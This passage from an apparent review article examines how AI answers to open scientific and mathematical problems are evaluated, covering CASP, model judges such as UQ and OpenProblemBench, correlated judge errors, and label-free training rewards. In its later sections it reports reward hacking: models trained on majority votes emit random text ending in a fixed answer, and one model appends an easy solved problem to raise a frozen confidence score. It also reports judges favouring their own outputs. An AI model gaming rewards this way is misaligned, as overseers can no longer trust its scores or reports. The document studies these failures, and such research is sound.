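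The assessors cannot compete in the part of the experiment they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, the assessors evaluate the predictions blindly with standard measures. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* reports that CASP's own centre now runs the calculations for some of the newer categories so that the assessors can concentrate on analysing the results.

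Evaluators can use a single measurement to grade many answers. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 round received over 128,000 submissions for 101 targets, or about 1,270 per target. A program can grade these by comparing each submitted shape with the measured one, whereas First Proof's referees had to read every proof.

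CASP also shows why evaluators should not pick the best prediction after learning the answer. For almost every target in the 2024 test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, at least one group submitted an accurate structure, but most individual methods had a substantial number of poor results. A drug designer who didn't yet know the answer would have had to guess which group to trust.

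### Predicting unpublished laboratory results

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can predict the results of chemistry and biology experiments. Its 16 private tasks use 260 unpublished experiments on antibodies, chemical reactions and battery electrolytes. The laboratories had already measured the results, so this is a test with withheld answers rather than a prospective one, but the agents could not have found the results online or seen them in training.

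An agent receives a description of each experiment and ranks the candidates, for example solvents by how well they conduct electricity. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 on average for random rankings and −1 for a reversed one. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of candidates and D is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and measured ranks. If an agent swaps only the bottom two of four solvents, D is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

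Tu and colleagues tested 13 configurations, each a model with particular software and settings, and 12 ranked the experiments significantly better than chance. Among the 11 configurations with scores on at least nine tasks, average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.41, so the predictions were informative but far from reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 had scores on only three tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on only two, mostly because safety filters blocked the rest.

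Scores differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. All 13 configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when they ranked electrolytes by conductivity. When the task was to rank similar electrolytes by the range of voltages they can withstand, the 12 configurations with a score got between −0.55 and 0.07, which is no better than guessing and often worse. Tu and colleagues also gave the agents 100 tasks from published papers, where the agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Agreement among models would therefore have been a poor substitute for the laboratory results.

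*Apodex Discovery* describes a test in which an AI system ranks compounds by how likely they are to protect nerve cells in a model of Parkinson's disease and must explain how its leading candidates would work. The organisers fix the scoring method in advance and keep some reference results sealed until the rankings are final. The top candidates then go into a cell-survival experiment. Only this last stage is strictly prospective, because its outcome does not exist when the system ranks the compounds.

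These are Apodex's claims about its own benchmark, in which it also enters its own AI system. Because some outcomes may take years, Apodex separately grades how a system investigated, including how it used evidence and responded to errors. This grade is a proxy, since a careful investigation can still recommend a compound that fails.

### Experimental results can be wrong too

A laboratory result is an external label, but someone still has to interpret it. By 2024, some of the predicted structures in CASP were accurate enough to help correct the experimental ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that one assessor compared the predicted and experimental structures with the underlying microscope data and suggested possible improvements to the experimental structures of three targets. An evaluator who treated the original experimental structures as exact would have marked some correct details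 as errors.

Measurement error limits how high a score can go. For single proteins, the match between prediction and experiment barely improved from 2022 to 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty in the experiments rather than to weak prediction methods. A flat score could mean that the labels are no longer precise enough to detect further progress.

AI experiments are noisy as well. *TasteVal* (2026) asked models to predict the scores of machine-learning experiments from written descriptions. It also repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds, and estimated from the variation in results that even an ideal forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211 on its scale. In their published tasks, Tu and colleagues avoided groups of experiments with very similar results, because their order might be due to experimental error.

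The poor scores on the electrolytes' voltage range are also hard to interpret. Tu and colleagues' collaborators calculated this range from the voltages at which a reaction seemed to begin, and those voltages depend on how much current counts as a reaction. The agents may have shared a mistaken idea about the chemistry, but noisy measurements could also have produced the low scores.

Abram points out that many published papers contain errors, so a system that corrects an error in one would fail a test that uses that paper as the answer key.

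### Solved problems are not a random sample

Evaluators use retrospective tests to estimate how well a model would do on problems that are still open. But people and AI systems tend to solve the easier problems first, so the solved ones are probably easier on average.

Suppose there are 1,000 open problems, 100 fairly easy and 900 very hard. Over a year, mathematicians solve 50 of the easy ones and 9 of the hard ones, and an evaluator turns these 59 into a test. A model that can solve 40% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones would score 20 out of 59, or 34%. It would also solve 20 of the 941 problems that remain open, or about 2%.

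The results from OpenFrontiers-Bench show a similar imbalance. Across all the closed-book and frozen-retrieval runs, the seven models produced 53 correct solutions to the 40 solved problems, and 44 of those solutions were to the same three problems. People had solved all three with short constructions, and Yao and colleagues had given all three the lowest importance rating in the subset. The models succeeded in 52% of their attempts at these three problems, but in only 0.9% of their attempts at the other 37. They produced only one correct solution to any of the 21 problems with the highest importance rating.

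The way evaluators choose problems adds further bias. To enter the 50-problem subset, a solved problem needed either a complete Lean proof or a finite object that a computer could check, which favours questions that are easy to formalize. Selection also biases prospective tests, since a protein can't become a CASP target if no laboratory can measure its structure. But CASP deliberately looks for structures that AlphaFold 3, a leading prediction system, does not model well, so its targets may be harder than a typical protein and its scores may underestimate how well the methods work in everyday use.

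Including open problems in the same test gives a more direct comparison, but the numbers are small. No model solved any of the 10 open problems in the closed-book or frozen-retrieval runs. With the three low-importance problems excluded, models solved 5 of the 37 already-solved problems at least once in those runs. If the open problems were no harder, a random set of 10 would still produce no successes about 23% of the time.

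## Language models as judges without a reference answer

An evaluator can use a second language model to grade prose answers to open problems quickly. This *model judge* receives only the question and the answer.

### How UQ's judges work

Nie and colleagues built a set of model judges for UQ, their collection of 500 unanswered Stack Exchange questions. They call them "validators", because the aim is to rule out wrong answers rather than to certify correct ones. The main pipeline has three stages:

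1. *Cycle consistency*: the model infers from the answer alone what the question was, then compares its guess with the real question. This should catch answers that drift off topic or address a different problem.
2. *Fact and logic check*: the model looks for false claims, calculation errors and faulty reasoning. The prompt tells it to lean towards accepting a statement when it is unsure.
3. *Correctness*: the model works out a full or partial solution of its own and compares the answer with it. The prompt tells it to reject answers that contain any error, lack detail or merely say that the problem is open.

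The pipeline runs each of its three checks three times, and an answer moves on only if all three runs accept it, so an answer must be accepted nine times to pass. In the strictest version, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each run the whole pipeline and both must accept the answer.

The third stage is the hardest to trust on an open problem, because a model that cannot solve the problem may compare a correct answer with its own wrong one.

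The pipeline counts votes on verdicts rather than answers. An evaluator could instead ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer, but *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) leaves this method out of its study of research-level mathematics. The validity of a research solution often can't be reduced to a countable label.

### The test with hidden answers

Nie and colleagues tested the judges on answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions with known answers. Five models from 2025 each answered 100 different questions, giving 500 question–answer pairs. The judges did not see the reference answers. The two-model pipeline did best, with 85.4% accuracy, 40% precision and 24.6% recall.

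The counts behind these percentages give a clearer picture:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Rejected | 49 | 411 | 460 |
| Total | 65 | 435 | 500 |

The pipeline judged 427 answers correctly, accepting 16 and rejecting 411. A judge that rejected everything would have been right about 435, or 87%. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when most answers are wrong. The pipeline is still more useful than rejecting everything, because an answer it accepts has a 40% chance of being correct, compared with 13% for an answer picked at random.

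The same problem weakens part of the case for model judges. Nie and colleagues argue that models check hard answers better than they produce them, and that this gap widens as models improve. In one of their examples, o3 answered 20% of a sample of questions correctly but correctly judged 65% of other models' answers. If none of those models did better than 20%, a judge that rejected every answer would have been right at least 80% of the time.

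Simple judges accepted far too many wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked only whether each answer was correct, accepted 445 of the 500. Of those, 59 (13.3%) were correct, almost exactly the base rate, so its approval provided practically no information. But more checks don't always help. When Nie and colleagues extended o3's pipeline from three rounds to five, its precision fell from 31% to 26% and its recall from 34% to 25%.

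### Self-preference and unstable rankings

Nie and colleagues knew the true answers, so they could measure a judge's bias by subtracting each model's real accuracy from the accuracy the judge gave it. Gemini overrated its own answers much more than those of other models. OpenAI's models overrated one another, and Claude overrated every model. The three-stage o3 pipeline removed most of this bias.

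Biased judges can rank models incorrectly. Nie and colleagues ranked five answering models with six judges of varying strength, and only the strongest judge, the o3 pipeline, reproduced the true order. Four of the models came first under at least one judge. On open questions, an evaluator would not know which judge to trust, so Nie and colleagues advise against building a leaderboard from these verdicts alone.

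A model that is better at answering questions isn't necessarily better at judging answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3, but o3 was the better judge.

### The check on open questions

For the 500 open questions, Nie and colleagues then used the o3 pipeline, whose precision on the exam questions was 31%, rather than the stricter two-model one. Eight models produced 4,000 answers, and the pipeline passed 193 of them, covering 144 questions.

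Human reviewers examined 106 passing answers to 91 of these questions and found 11 correct answers, covering 10 of the questions (11%). This is well below 31%, as one would expect if fewer of the answers were correct to begin with. Nie and colleagues warn that the reviewed sample leans towards wrong answers, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, and the judge could not look up references.

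Some of the positive verdicts were tentative. The person who posted one of the solved questions, about statistics, said the answer seemed correct at first sight and planned to study the details later. A co-author of the study, a doctoral candidate in mathematics, also thought the approach was sound but acknowledged that there might be minor errors.

In a separate comparison on 25 open questions, the judge and human reviewers agreed on every answer from three of the four models, but all of these agreements were rejections. The judge accepted three of the fourth model's answers, and the reviewers accepted one.

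These results and the models tested date from 2025, and human review has moved slowly since. In June 2026, UQ's public leaderboard still listed 10 solved questions. The judge had accepted 88 of GPT-5's 500 answers, the highest pass rate, but no person had confirmed any of the 88.

### OpenProblemBench

OpenProblemBench is a newer test that relies entirely on model judges. Li and colleagues gave its 82 problems, which include Goldbach's conjecture, to seven models. The models could run code for up to 12 hours per problem but could not use the internet. Four judges separately reviewed each of the 574 submissions, producing 2,296 reviews.

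A judge first lists what a solution must establish, then checks the assumptions and decisive steps, and may repeat calculations. It must not fill in a missing lemma itself. It marks the problem as solved, partially solved or unsolved, and grades partial progress as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough.

The table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge considered solved:

| Solver | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max |
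|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks first under all four judges, but its solve rate is 18.3% under one, 15.9% under another and 11.0% under the other two. The order below it changes with the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol is second by a wide margin when it grades itself, but Qwen3.8-Max is second under the other three judges, tied with Kimi K3 under one of them.

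No human expert has confirmed any of these verdicts, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend that experts review a sample without knowing who wrote each solution. The best place to start would be the ten problems for which all four judges accepted the same submission. Eight of those submissions came from GPT-6 Astra.

### Favouritism or a higher standard

GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI judge, gave both OpenAI solvers their highest scores from any judge and the other five solvers their lowest. It may favour arguments that resemble its own, or it may be a stricter judge that catches errors the others miss, and OpenAI's solutions may contain fewer of those errors.

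If GPT-5.6 Sol were only stricter than the other judges, it would give every solver a lower score. Strictness can therefore explain the five low scores but not GPT-6 Astra's 15. To explain the 15, GPT-5.6 Sol would also have to accept some correct proofs that the other judges wrongly rejected, which is possible if it is better at mathematics than they are.

If experts checked everything and found that GPT-6 Astra had solved 15 problems and GLM-5.3 had solved one, GPT-5.6 Sol's totals for these two models would be exactly right. If the experts found 9 and 6 instead, its totals would be the furthest off. The table is consistent with both outcomes, and determining which is correct requires external labels, not just further analysis of the same verdicts.

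The grades for partial progress are weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is not biased against every competitor. It graded only one of GLM-5.3-Flash's solutions as complete, but it rated 74 others as nontrivial or breakthrough progress, while the other judges gave between 34 and 51 such ratings. It also found exaggerated claims in only 25 of GLM-5.3-Flash's submissions, while the others found them in 60 to 76. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to apply a stricter standard for complete solutions, but that doesn't explain why it graded GPT-6 Astra's solutions as complete more often than the other judges did.

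The other judges did not consistently favor their own solutions. Kimi K3 gave its own solutions a higher score than any other judge did, but it gave Qwen3.8-Max's solutions the same score. Qwen3.8-Max credited itself with six solved problems, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each credited it with seven.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that a model may score its own answers highly because it is biased or because the answers are good, and separates the two by subtracting trusted "gold" judgments. An evaluation of open problems has no gold judgments to subtract, so both explanations remain open. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared model judges with human experts, who passed 67.7% of the university-level proofs. Some models were much more lenient than the experts and others, including Grok 4, were significantly harsher, so large differences in strictness are common.

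*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that when judges weren't told who had made each selection they rated, self-preference disappeared after controlling for quality and the judge's severity. When selections were labeled, judges gave higher ratings to those labeled as their own and lower ratings to those labeled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. Evaluators should therefore remove model names before judging, but this would not help if a judge prefers its own style of argument.

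### Why four judges are not four witnesses

Agreement between judges is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of four judges wrongly accepts 10% of flawed proofs. If their errors are independent, all four will accept about one flawed proof in 10,000, but if they all miss the same errors, they will accept one in ten. Models trained on similar text with similar methods are likely to miss at least some of the same errors.

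Statisticians can express this loss as an effective number of judges,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, every judge counts fully. If ρ is 1, any number of judges is worth one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, any number of similar judges would be worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent ones.

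The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the almost 100% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, since the task involves interpretation.

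Better models may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors were correlated at 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies helped little, because errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

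Mixing strong and weak judges increased independence more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached by themselves.

Neither study tested judges of research proofs, so the exact figures may not apply to OpenProblemBench. If its four judges had error correlations between 0.39 and 0.56, they would be equivalent to about 1.5 to 1.8 independent judges. Nobody can calculate the real figure yet, because identifying a judge's errors requires external labels. The ten unanimous verdicts are good candidates for expert review, but they are much weaker evidence than agreement among four separate referees would be.

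Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a set of 300 proof tasks from theoretical computer science, when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its votes were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so further votes from it would add little. Critiques by a different model were more informative, ranking a correct proof above an incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time. However, the benchmark grades proofs with a verifier that is itself a prompted language model. If "correct" here means that the verifier approved, errors it shares with the critic would make the critiques look more reliable than they are.

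### Newer measurements on proofs

Judges have probably improved since the UQ study, but the newer tests use different tasks, so their scores don't show by how much. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) accepted a competition-level proof only if three model judges all passed it. This rule's verdict differed from the human grader's on 121 of 1,000 proofs. It accepted 45 that the grader failed and rejected 76 that the grader passed.

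Some of these disagreements were not clear mistakes by the judges. In 32 of the 45 false acceptances, the human grader gave a 4 or 5, but the judges could only choose 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a mostly correct proof with a gap either down to a fail or up to a pass. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades and agreed with the judges on 18. This suggests that many cases were borderline, but GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges.

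Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that accuracy in verifying competition-level proofs depended on the prompt for every model they tested. Smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones, but up to about 25% less consistent. With better prompts, some smaller models matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

More advanced mathematics is harder to judge. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that leading models still missed critical errors in advanced proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) has the closest test to open problems. It used 94 AI-written solutions to First Proof problems, of which 59 were invalid and 35 valid. It deliberately used weak models as judges, to imitate judging a problem beyond the judge's ability.

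The scores in that test appear to be the percentage of invalid proofs that a method rejects while keeping mistaken rejections of valid ones below a limit. A single judge based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0, and a vote over 16 judgments by the same model scored 35.9. OSVerify, in which one component proposes errors and another votes on them, scored 58.0, or 62.3 after extra training. At 62.3%, about 22 of the 59 invalid proofs would pass. Even if all 35 valid proofs passed, only about 61% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

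### Using judges to save expert time

A judge with 40% precision can't certify a solution, but it can reduce the number of answers experts have to read. The table shows how several of the UQ judges performed on the 500 exam answers. The counts are reconstructed from the published percentages, and a few judgments by o3 are missing.

| Filter | Answers left to read | Correct answers among them | Answers read per correct one |
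|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 65 | 7.7 |
| o3, simple prompt | 246 | 51 | 4.8 |
| o3, correctness check, majority of three | 156 | 42 | 3.7 |
| o3, three-stage pipeline | 71 | 22 | 3.2 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both pipelines | 40 | 16 | 2.5 |

With the strictest filter, an expert would read 92% fewer answers, and would need to read about a third as much to find each correct one. Filtering helps more when there are more answers than people could read. Nobody would have refereed all 4,000 answers to the UQ questions, but reviewers could check 106 of those that passed. Google DeepMind's search through the Erdős problems relied on a model's review in the same way.

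Filtering also discards correct answers before anyone reads them. The strictest filter discards 49 of the 65 correct answers, while the majority vote by o3 discards 23 and still cuts the reading by more than two-thirds. A mathematician who only wants to find a few new results may reasonably prefer the strictest filter, but an evaluator who uses it to measure how many problems a model can solve would miss three-quarters of the model's successes. The share missed could also differ between models if the judge favours some of them.

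## Metrics that reward a model for agreeing with itself

A model judge may share the errors of the system it grades, but it is at least a separate system. Evaluators can save even more effort by doing without a judge and measuring how well a model agrees with itself. There are three common ways to do this:

- *Majority vote*: the model answers the same question many times, and the evaluator counts how many answers match the most common one.
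- *Confidence*: the evaluator reads the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its own answer.
- *Coherence*: the evaluator checks whether the model's answers to related questions fit together, for instance whether it calls both a statement and its negation true.

Developers also use these measures as rewards in *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to be more likely to repeat outputs that score well. Training experiments are a good test of the measures because they push scores as high as they will go, and researchers can then use an answer key to check whether correctness rose too.

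### When voting helps

In majority-vote training, the model answers a question k times, and each answer a earns the reward

r(a) = 1 if a is the most common of the k answers, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the five answers are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 7. The three 12s each get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If the right answer is 15, the only correct attempt gets no reward.

Voting helps when the right answer is the one the model is most likely to give. The right answer can win with 20% of the votes if no wrong answer gets as many, and can lose with 45% if a single wrong answer gets 50%.

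Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze majority votes between two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If each attempt is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, a vote among m attempts is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mγ²). For a model that is right 70% of the time, that is at most 7.1% with 33 attempts and 0.6% with 65. But if the model is right only 30% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong, with a probability of at least 92.9% for 33 attempts and 99.4% for 65.

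An evaluator without labels generally can't tell which case applies, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one. Wang and colleagues therefore try to fix only the errors that come from taking too few samples. Their method makes more cautious updates when the vote is split, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests. It can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

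### Agreement can rise without accuracy

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on problem A. On problem B, it is right 30% of the time, gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and gives other wrong answers the remaining 10% of the time.

The most common answer accounts for 70% of the attempts on A and 60% on B, so average agreement is 65%. Average accuracy is (70% + 30%)/2 = 50%.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when a model is trained with the majority-vote reward, the probability of its most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. After this training, the model is always right on A and always wrong on B. Agreement has risen from 65% to 100%, but accuracy is still 50%.

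If a share s of the problems resemble A and the rest resemble B, training changes accuracy from 0.3 + 0.4s to s. Training therefore raises accuracy when more than half the problems resemble A and lowers it when fewer do.

| Problems like A | Agreement before | Agreement after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 100% | 66% | 90% |
| 50% | 65% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
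| 10% | 61% | 100% | 34% | 10% |

An evaluator without external labels sees only the two agreement columns, which look much the same in every row.

Open problems probably belong in the bottom row or below it. Li and colleagues report that the best model's solve rate on OpenProblemBench averaged only 14.0% across the four model judges, so on most problems the right answer is unlikely to be the model's most common one. A model may do even worse on an open problem than on Problem B. If it never finds the right answer, training can't lower its accuracy, but agreement can still reach 100%.

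The example assumes that training on one problem doesn't affect the others. In practice it can, which is one reason voting does better in the experiments than in the table.

### Gains without an answer key

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a test's questions without showing them the answers. The model produced 64 responses to each question, and the researchers used the most common answer as the label. They trained the model on 32 of those responses and used the real answers only to measure accuracy.

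Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

A smaller version of the model ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy on AMC, another competition. If each problem had settled on its initial majority answer, as in the example, accuracy could not have exceeded that of the first vote. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain to repeated voting, which produces better labels as the model improves.

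Confidence can work as a reward too. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called *self-certainty*. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the steps of the answer:

self-certainty = −(1/(n·V)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢⱼ)

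Here n is the length of the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary and pᵢⱼ is the probability of word j at step i. The formula does not include the correct answer. With a vocabulary of two words, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a score of 0, 90% and 10% give 0.51, and 99% and 1% give 1.61.

Zhao and colleagues trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems with three different rewards. They then tested it on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH500) and programming tasks (LiveCodeBench):

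| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Training on voting worked about as well as training on real answers. Training on confidence worked only slightly worse than real answers in mathematics and clearly better in programming. After training on confidence, the model was also more confident in its correct MATH500 answers than in its incorrect ones, so confidence is some evidence of correctness on problems of this kind.

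### Where the early gains come from

Some of the improvement has little to do with mathematics. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-3B on its own confidence, then examined 496 of its MATH500 responses. A response counted as correct only if it had the right answer in the required format.

After 20 training steps, correct responses had risen from 260 to 288, and badly formatted responses had fallen from 67 to 3. But the number of responses with the right answer in any format had gone from 291 to 289, so the model had learned to present answers it could already find.

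The results from TTRL suggest something similar. Before training, a small Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, so mathematical difficulty was probably not the main obstacle. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or word fragments), against a limit of 3,072, so it may often have reached the limit before finishing. Training cut the average on these problems to 624 tokens and raised accuracy to 71.2%. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

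Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation for the gains, which they call a "Lucky Hit". On AIME, the initial vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of attempts received the same reward they would have received with the real answer key. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so when the majority answer was wrong, most of the other wrong answers differed from it and correctly received 0.

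The reward can be accurate for most attempts even when the vote picks a wrong answer. Suppose that 5 of 100 attempts are right, 15 give the same wrong answer and the other 80 are scattered among different wrong answers. The vote picks the answer given by the 15. The 80 scattered attempts correctly earn 0, so the reward is 80% accurate, but all 15 attempts that earn a positive reward are wrong. Training on this problem would teach the model to give that wrong answer every time.

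Some later methods address this weakness. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when the consensus is strong and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a vote keeps only the most common answer from dozens of attempts. A leading answer with 17% of the attempts becomes the label just as one with 95% does.

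### What happens when training continues

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority-vote training for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three problem collections and tested it on separate competitions, so the model could not succeed by settling on answers to the test questions. With each collection, the model's accuracy peaked at roughly double its level before training.

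On the hardest collection, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model's reward jumped at almost the same time. The researchers read its outputs and found essentially random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. A model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself perfectly and so earns the maximum reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because all the other attempts also ended in 0.

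Confidence rewards often fail in a similar way. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for self-certainty, its MATH500 accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.3% after 20 training steps, then fell to 45.4% after 80. The number of correct answers, regardless of format, fell from 289 at step 20 to 261 at step 40. (The paper's text gives 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261.) The model also used words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which often introduce a correction, less often. The researchers conclude that training first reduced the model's indecision and then made it overconfident in its first idea.

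An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B got worse from the start, dropping from 63.6% to 49.6% over 80 steps. This fits the formatting explanation, since such a model has less to gain from learning to format its answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math was an exception. It had much more mathematical training, and its MATH500 accuracy kept rising, from 53.2% to 67.0%.

Zhao and colleagues found that their confidence reward stayed stable as long as the model being trained also supplied the confidence scores. When a frozen copy of the original model supplied them, the trained model learned after about 100 steps to raise its score by appending an easy, already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy then collapsed. Zhang and colleagues saw a decline even with up-to-date confidence scores, although both teams trained the same model on the same collection. The reason is unclear, but the teams may have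 trained for different lengths of time, or the result may be sensitive to small differences in the settings.

Freezing worked better for votes than for confidence scores. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every training problem and used those answers as the labels throughout. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as continual voting. The two results are compatible because later text can't change a frozen vote's answer, but it still determines a frozen confidence score, so the model can learn to write text that scores well.

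Easier problems also help. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO with the strongest majorities, which they could identify without an answer key, and the collapse did not appear even after three passes through the data. This filtering had probably removed many of the problems that resemble B in the worked example. Filtering open problems the same way would discard most of what the test is meant to measure.

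Other researchers have confirmed the collapse and tried to prevent it. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the majority answer's accuracy fell sharply in three Qwen models trained by voting, and that a method using rephrased versions of each question stayed stable. Rephrasing can expose answers that depend on a question's wording, but not errors that recur in both versions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round to the next, and uses a tool to check the consensus against evidence from outside the model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says researchers still have not settled when training without labels works.

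### Looking for truth inside the model

Votes and confidence scores depend on what a model writes. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), introduced by Burns and colleagues (2022) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looks instead for a sign of truth in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. It works as follows:

1. Turn each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". For example, "Is 91 prime? Yes" and "Is 91 prime? No".
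2. Feed both statements to the model and record its activations.
3. Adjust the activations to remove the general difference between texts that end in "yes" and texts that end in "no".
4. Train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to turn the activations into two probabilities: p⁺ that the "yes" statement is true, and p⁻ that the "no" statement is true.

The probe sees no correct answers. Its training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

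L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 50%, so the right-hand term penalises probabilities near 50%. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues found that the probe was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly, across six models and ten sets of questions. The method assumes that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way.

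Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this idea is wrong. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the left-hand term becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The right-hand term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is 0. A probe that detects even numbers of letters therefore gets a perfect score.

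There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and every one has a loss of zero, including the correct set of answers and its exact opposite.

In practice, a simple probe can detect only properties that stand out in the activations. Truth may be one of them, which would explain the good results. But when Farquhar and colleagues added a randomly chosen, irrelevant word to the end of each statement, the probe could learn to detect that word instead of the answer. When they included a fictional character's opinion, it could learn to predict her opinion.

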